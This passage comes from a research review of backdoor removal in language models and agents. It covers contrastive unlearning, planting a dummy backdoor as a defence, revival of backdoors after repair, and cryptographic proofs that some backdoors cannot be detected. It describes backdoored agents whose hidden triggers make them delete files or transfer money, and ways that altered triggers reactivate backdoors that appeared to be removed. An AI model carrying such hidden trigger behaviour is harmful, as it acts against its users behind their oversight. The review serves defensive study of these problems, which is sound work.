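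A defender who still has the training set can estimate the trigger from that instead. Chapagain, Hamdi and Filali Boubrahimi (2026), in *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal*, first run a clustering program that picks out groups of suspiciously similar examples. They take whatever is overrepresented in those groups as the trigger, whether a word, a phrase or a sentence structure. They then insert it into clean texts and train the model to treat both versions alike:

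loss = error on clean text + difference between the two predictions + 0.1 × difference between the two internal representations + 0.05 × squared distance from the original weights

Training in reverse on the poison only makes the attacker's answer less likely, and the second and third terms address this weakness. If a classifier sorts news into four categories, for example, the trigger can still push stories into a different wrong category. The attack success rate then looks very low, because it counts only the category the attacker chose.

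Chapagain and colleagues tested five models, from the small classifier DistilBERT to Llama 2, Mistral and Qwen2 models with about 7 billion weights, on judging film reviews, detecting hate speech and sorting news. They compared each model's accuracy on texts containing the trigger with the accuracy of a model retrained without the poison. The table gives the average gap in percentage points over the 15 combinations of model and task.

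| Trigger | Gap after their repair | Gap after the best rival repair |
|---|---|---|
| Rare word | 1.3 | 1.7 |
| Fixed phrase | 2.0 | 2.7 |
| Unusual sentence structure | 4.2 | 4.7 |

Their method had the smaller gap in 30 of the 45 settings. It failed worst with Mistral on news stories rewritten with the unusual sentence structure, where the repaired model got 46.8% right and the retrained one got 78.5%. The best competing method did no better there.

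By this measure, a gap of one or two points is close to what retraining achieves. But these models are classifiers with a handful of possible answers. Chapagain and colleagues also needed the poisoned training set to find the trigger, so someone who downloaded a model without its data can't use the method. They did not check how accurately the clustering program picked out the poison, so a failure could come from a bad estimate of the trigger or from the repair itself.

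### Why removing one backdoor can remove another

Bouger and colleagues trained models to ignore one backdoor trigger at a time and found that this often suppressed other backdoors too. If that holds generally, a defender with only the weights could suppress the attacker's backdoor by planting a second one with a trigger they know, then training the model to ignore that trigger.

Bouger and colleagues used six models from the Qwen3, Llama 3 and Gaperon families. Each backdoor had a trigger of three unusual words. In each removal, only about 200 of the training texts contained the trigger. Scores on three standard benchmarks were less than a point lower after this training than after the same training on clean text.

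To explain which backdoors fall together, they measured how far each removal changed the activity of every attention head and MLP on prompts containing a given trigger. They compared that profile with the one from removing that trigger's backdoor directly:

distance = sum over components of | average change from the other removal − average change from the direct removal |

Less of the backdoor remained when the distance was shorter, with a rank correlation between 0.88 and 0.95 in the Qwen and Llama models and about 0.7 in Gaperon. The relationship looked like a threshold, because attack success stayed high while the distance shrank, then dropped abruptly.

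Gaperon is the most useful case because its French and German triggers were planted during pretraining. Removing the backdoor for either trigger also removed the other. Removing a lower-case backdoor planted later weakened both the French and German backdoors, so removing one backdoor can also weaken those planted at an earlier stage of training.

Backdoors that produced a fixed sentence were the exception, since they still worked almost fully in Llama 3.1 8B after any of the other kinds was removed. All the triggers also had the same form, so the models may partly have learned to ignore any three odd words in a row. When Bouger and colleagues replaced one trigger with a row of emoji, removing the French backdoor hardly affected the emoji one, though removing the emoji one weakened the French one. They tested only one pair this way, and suggest that another pair might have shown more transfer.

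A defender can't use the distance to check whether the repair has worked, because calculating it requires removing the unknown backdoor directly. Bouger and colleagues also planted all their backdoors before removing any. They propose adding a new backdoor afterwards as a defence but did not test this.

*Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) proposes the same two steps, planting a backdoor with a known trigger and then retraining the model to respond safely to that trigger. It gives a similar reason, that backdoors for the same task can cause very similar changes inside a model even when their triggers differ.

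### Planting a second backdoor on purpose

Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026) tried the defence on a large scale in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, using Qwen3-8B as an agent with tools for banking, office work and everyday tasks. The original backdoors had triggers such as the user's location, network address or language, and made the agent do things like delete files or transfer money. When first planted, they worked on nearly all triggered tasks and almost never activated without the trigger.

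Huang and colleagues then acted as the defender and fine-tuned the agent to learn a second backdoor, with a different trigger and a different action. In 15 of the 115 experiments, the agent did not learn the second backdoor. The table shows what happened to the original backdoor in the other 100.

| Original backdoor after the second was planted | Experiments |
|---|---|
| Erased: harmful action on under 5% of triggered tasks | 56 |
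| Action gone, but the agent still recognised the trigger | 19 |
| Partly survived | 10 |
| Still worked on at least half of triggered tasks | 15 |

They could measure recognition of the trigger separately from the harmful action because the poisoned examples had taught the agent to write a fixed phrase whenever it met the trigger. Measured by the harmful action alone, the original attack had almost stopped in 75 of the 100 experiments. But in eight of the 19 cases in the second row, the old trigger set off the second backdoor's action at least half the time. Huang and colleagues found this in some of the "erased" cases as well.

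The paper describes the second backdoor as having a benign response, but the experiments drew its action from the same list of harmful ones. A real defender would choose a harmless action, so that an attacker's trigger could at worst set off that action. It is not clear from these results whether a harmless action would displace the original as effectively as a harmful one.

The next step was to unlearn the second backdoor by fine-tuning on examples where its trigger appears and the agent behaves properly. This brought the original backdoor below 5% in 35 of 40 runs. It worked in 21 of 22 runs when the examples showed the agent carrying on with the task, and in 14 of 18 when they showed it pointing out the trigger and declining the harmful action. When the agent was trained to carry on with the task, its success on ordinary tasks fell by about 4 percentage points, from a starting rate of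 between 50% and 69%.

Huang and colleagues conclude that the second step removes almost all the backdoors that survive the first. The 40 runs include a disproportionate number of backdoors that the first step had already weakened, so the result of 35 out of 40 overstates the second step's own effect. It is still a strong result for the whole procedure, because none of the procedure's training data contained the original trigger or action.

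It is less clear how much of the effect comes from the second backdoor, because the main results don't include a comparison with the same amount of fine-tuning on harmless tasks and no second backdoor. Clean training had no effect in Bouger and colleagues' experiments but has removed other backdoors, so it could account for part of the 56%.

The set phrase may also have helped. Triggers of the same type, such as two different cities, shared a phrase, and the original backdoor never persisted when the second one used the same type of trigger. Where the agent still recognized the old trigger, that trigger also caused the new action more often in same-type pairs (six of ten cases) than in different-type pairs (two of nine). This is likely because the second round of fine-tuning gave a new meaning to a phrase the agent already wrote. An attacker has no reason to make an agent announce its trigger,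 and without the phrase the two backdoors might have less in common.

Durability also depended on which language model wrote the poisoned examples. Huang and colleagues took five backdoors that had survived the first step at rates of 54% to 77% and planted them again using examples written by a different model. The new versions worked just as well at first, but planting the second backdoor erased four of the five. An attacker could presumably run the same comparison and keep the examples that produce lasting backdoors.

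All of this comes from one model and one test environment.

### Several backdoors in one model

An attacker can plant several backdoors in the hope that one survives. Huang and colleagues planted two, three or four together and then added the defender's backdoor. This erased the originals in 28 of 78 cases (36%), compared with 56% for backdoors planted alone. In most of the additional cases where backdoors survived, they survived only partially, or the agent still recognised the trigger but didn't carry out the original action.

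The unlearning step made up for most of this. In 19 of the 21 cases followed further, it brought the original backdoor below 5%.

They also tested a defender who knows one of the attacker's triggers, perhaps from a scanner, and unlearns only that one. This always removed the targeted backdoor, and it also removed 52 of the 60 backdoors planted alongside it. The failures were clustered, and unlearning the network-address trigger helped least against the other backdoors. In one case, a backdoor that sent money still worked every time after that trigger was unlearned. A team that finds and removes one backdoor while investigating an incident would therefore probably remove any others planted with it, but couldn't assume so.

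### Traces of the trigger after the repair

Huang and colleagues examined a repaired agent with the Jacobian lens, a tool that estimates which words a layer's activity is pushing the model towards. When they gave the agent the original trigger, it answered normally, and words from that answer dominated the final layers. But words connected with the trigger were still among the ten strongest in the middle layers.

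That looks like suppression, but the evidence is weak and comes from a single illustrated case. Before the repair, trigger-related words were also prominent when the agent read a harmless network address, so their presence doesn't show that the agent was detecting the trigger. Huang and colleagues also built the lens from the backdoor training examples instead of general text, which may have made those words more likely to appear.

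A trace of a backdoor is not necessarily dangerous. A model taught to point out a trigger and refuse the harmful action must recognise the trigger. In three models repaired this way, recognition of the defender's own trigger stayed at 100% while the rate of the harmful action fell to zero.

### Testing with and without the true trigger

A defender facing an unknown backdoor can run the same repairs as these researchers but can't check the result with the true trigger.

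Passing an ordinary test is almost no evidence that a model has no backdoor, either before or after a repair. If one request in a million contains the trigger, 10,000 random test requests have about a 1% chance of including it.

The defender can check that their own backdoor is gone, but they can infer little from this about the attacker's. In Huang and colleagues' 40 runs, the defender's backdoor disappeared completely in 37 and worked only 1% or 2% of the time in the other three. The attacker's backdoor still worked at least 5% of the time in five runs. So in at least two runs, the defender would have found their own backdoor completely gone while the attacker's still worked.

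Running a trigger scanner on the repaired model is more informative, but Bullwinkel and colleagues' scanner missed six of 47 backdoored models that nobody had tried to repair. Its last step also depends on the model misbehaving, so it can't distinguish a backdoor that is gone from one that is only suppressed. The first step might do better, because a repaired model that still recites poisoned examples clearly retains some of the poisoning. Bullwinkel and colleagues did not scan repaired models, so nobody knows how often one would still recite them.

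Other tests need data that only the experimenter has. A membership test needs the suspect examples, and a relearning test like Fu and Gao's needs poisoned examples to train on. These tests can show that a repair method works on known backdoors, but a defender who relies on that result has to assume that the unknown backdoor resembles the ones in the study. An attacker therefore has a reason to design a backdoor that differs from them.

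### Backdoors that came back

Two 2024 studies re-examined repairs that appeared to have worked and found that the backdoor was easy to revive. Both studied models that handle images.

In *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*, Min, Qin and colleagues tested image classifiers after five leading repair methods had brought the attack success rate down to a low level. When they briefly trained the repaired classifiers on a small set that included a few poisoned images, the backdoor returned in all of them. Even for the two methods that had looked best, attack success rose again by an average of 82% and 85%. It stayed low in classifiers that had never seen the poison before this training, so the repaired ones must have kept some part of the backdoor.

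The same retraining did not bring the backdoor back after one kind of repair, in which the defender knew the true trigger and trained the classifier on triggered pictures with their correct labels. This is a good reason to try to recover the trigger before attempting a repair.

To explain the difference, Min and colleagues mixed the weights of the poisoned and repaired models in varying proportions:

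mixed weights = (1 − *t*) × poisoned weights + *t* × repaired weights

They found that the ordinary repairs had left the models close to the region where the backdoor works, so a little retraining could push them back into it. The repair with the true trigger had moved the model much further away. They then designed a method that moves the model further along this line, using an estimated trigger in place of the true one. The backdoor was much harder to revive in models repaired this way.

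Revival by retraining requires an attacker who can change the defender's model. Zhu, Liang and Wu (2024), in *Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense through Re-Activation Attack*, studied an attacker who can't. They first measured how much of a backdoor was left inside a repaired model, by comparing the activity of backdoor-related neurons on triggered inputs. For each layer,

share remaining = (similarity of repaired to poisoned − similarity of clean to poisoned) / (1 − similarity of clean to poisoned)

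The average over layers is 1 for the poisoned model and 0 for a clean one. In repaired models it stayed high even when attack success had fallen almost to zero. Zhu and colleagues showed that a slightly altered version of the original trigger could reactivate the backdoor. This worked both when the attacker could only send inputs and see the output scores, and when they prepared the new trigger on repaired models of their own. The experiments covered nine attacks and eight defences, and some used CLIP, a model that matches pictures with captions.

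An altered trigger is more worrying than retraining because an attacker could use it against a model that someone else is running. But a small change to an input can also make many clean classifiers fail, as Min and colleagues found in a similar experiment. The measurement inside the network doesn't have this problem, but it requires the trigger, the poisoned model and a clean model, so it too is a test only experimenters can run.

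Later work confirms, on a smaller scale, that retraining can revive a backdoor in models that produce text. Fu and Gao's repaired adapter relearned its backdoor faster than a clean model learned it, and so far the pruned models in *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* fit the same pattern.

There is less evidence that an altered trigger can revive a backdoor in a repaired language model. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that altered triggers often work, but they tested models that nobody had repaired. Huang and colleagues' results also support the possibility, since old triggers set off new actions in their agents after the original attack success rate had dropped to zero.

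Neither Huang and colleagues nor Bouger and colleagues report a relearning test, so their results are strong evidence that the behaviour stopped but don't show how easily someone could bring it back. A defender who removes their own backdoor trains on its true trigger, so that backdoor should resist revival about as well as the ones in Min and colleagues' successful repair. The attacker's backdoor might be easier to revive because the training only reaches it indirectly.

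### Backdoors that nobody can detect

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, proved that no practical test can detect some backdoors without the trigger. Their proofs cover two situations in which the attacker is a company that trains a classifier for a client.

In the first, the client can only send inputs and read the answers. The attacker builds the backdoor from a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. The altered classifier checks whether part of each input is a valid signature for the rest. If it is, the classifier gives the attacker's answer, and otherwise it behaves normally. To find an input on which the altered classifier differs from the original, the client would have to forge a signature. The proof works for any classifier and assumes only that one-way functions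 exist, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Nearly all of modern cryptography relies on the same assumption.

Even someone who can read all the weights can't recover a working trigger for this backdoor without the key. They might, however, notice the part of the network that checks signatures, which the construction isn't designed to hide.

In the second situation the client has everything, including the weights and the training data, and still can't tell. This proof covers only a simple kind of network:

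answer = sign of Σ *w*ᵢ · cos(2π(*g*ᵢ · input + *b*ᵢ))

Training sets the *w*ᵢ, while the *g*ᵢ and *b*ᵢ are random numbers that stay fixed. The attacker follows the normal training procedure but picks the random numbers so that they contain a hidden pattern. Adding a secret vector to any input then flips the sign of every cosine, which flips the answer. Distinguishing these numbers from truly random ones would require solving lattice problems that cryptographers believe are too hard even for quantum computers. A second version, for a network with one layer of a more common type, relies on a different hardness assumption.

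Another theorem shows that an attacker can rewrite any neural network as one of similar size that computes the same answers but has a gradient of zero for every loss, so gradient descent never changes it, however long the client later trains it. The theorem does not cover a client who resets or deletes weights.

The attacker in these proofs controls the training or the finished network, like someone who uploads a tampered checkpoint. Someone who plants web pages controls neither, so the proofs don't show that poisoned training data creates undetectable backdoors. Goldwasser and colleagues write that backdoors from data poisoning would probably be detectable, because known statistical methods can find them. The hidden-pattern result also doesn't cover networks in which every layer is trained, as in a language model. For large language models, the theorems rule out any general guarantee that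 a test will find every backdoor, but they leave open how well tests can detect backdoors from poisoned data.

### Removing a backdoor without detecting it

A backdoor that nobody can detect may still be removable. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) compares removing such a backdoor to washing your hands, which removes germs you can't see and does no harm if there are none.

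The simplest case is a model whose correct answers follow a linear function *f*, so that

*f*(*x*) = *f*(*x* + *r*) − *f*(*r*)

for any *r*. Suppose a defender suspects that the model has a backdoor at the input *x*. They never ask about *x*. They pick a random *r*, ask the model about *x* + *r* and about *r*, and subtract. The attacker may have chosen *x*, but they had no control over *r*. If the model gives wrong answers on 1% of inputs, at least 98% of these random pairs avoid all of them. The defender repeats the calculation with new values of *r* and combines the results so that the few bad ones don't matter.

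The random inputs have to look like ordinary ones, because the model is only known to be accurate on those. Much of the proofs is devoted to choosing pairs that satisfy both conditions. This also distinguishes the method from the older idea of averaging the model's answers over small random changes to the input. An attacker can defeat averaging by corrupting the model's answers on all inputs near *x*, which barely affects its overall accuracy.

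Goldwasser and colleagues prove versions of this result for cases where the correct answers are close to a linear function, a polynomial, or a Fourier-heavy function, a class that includes shallow decision trees. For Fourier-heavy functions, the method produces a whole clean model. The result must be essentially the same as a model drawn from a clean source that had no contact with the suspect model. This is close to exact removal, and the defender achieves it without looking at the weights, the trigger or the poison.

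The guarantee depends on the task having a known mathematical form, and nobody has such a formula for the right continuation of an arbitrary text. The 2024 paper also proves that no method can work for every task. Goldwasser and colleagues call their results preliminary evidence that similar techniques could one day work on real systems.
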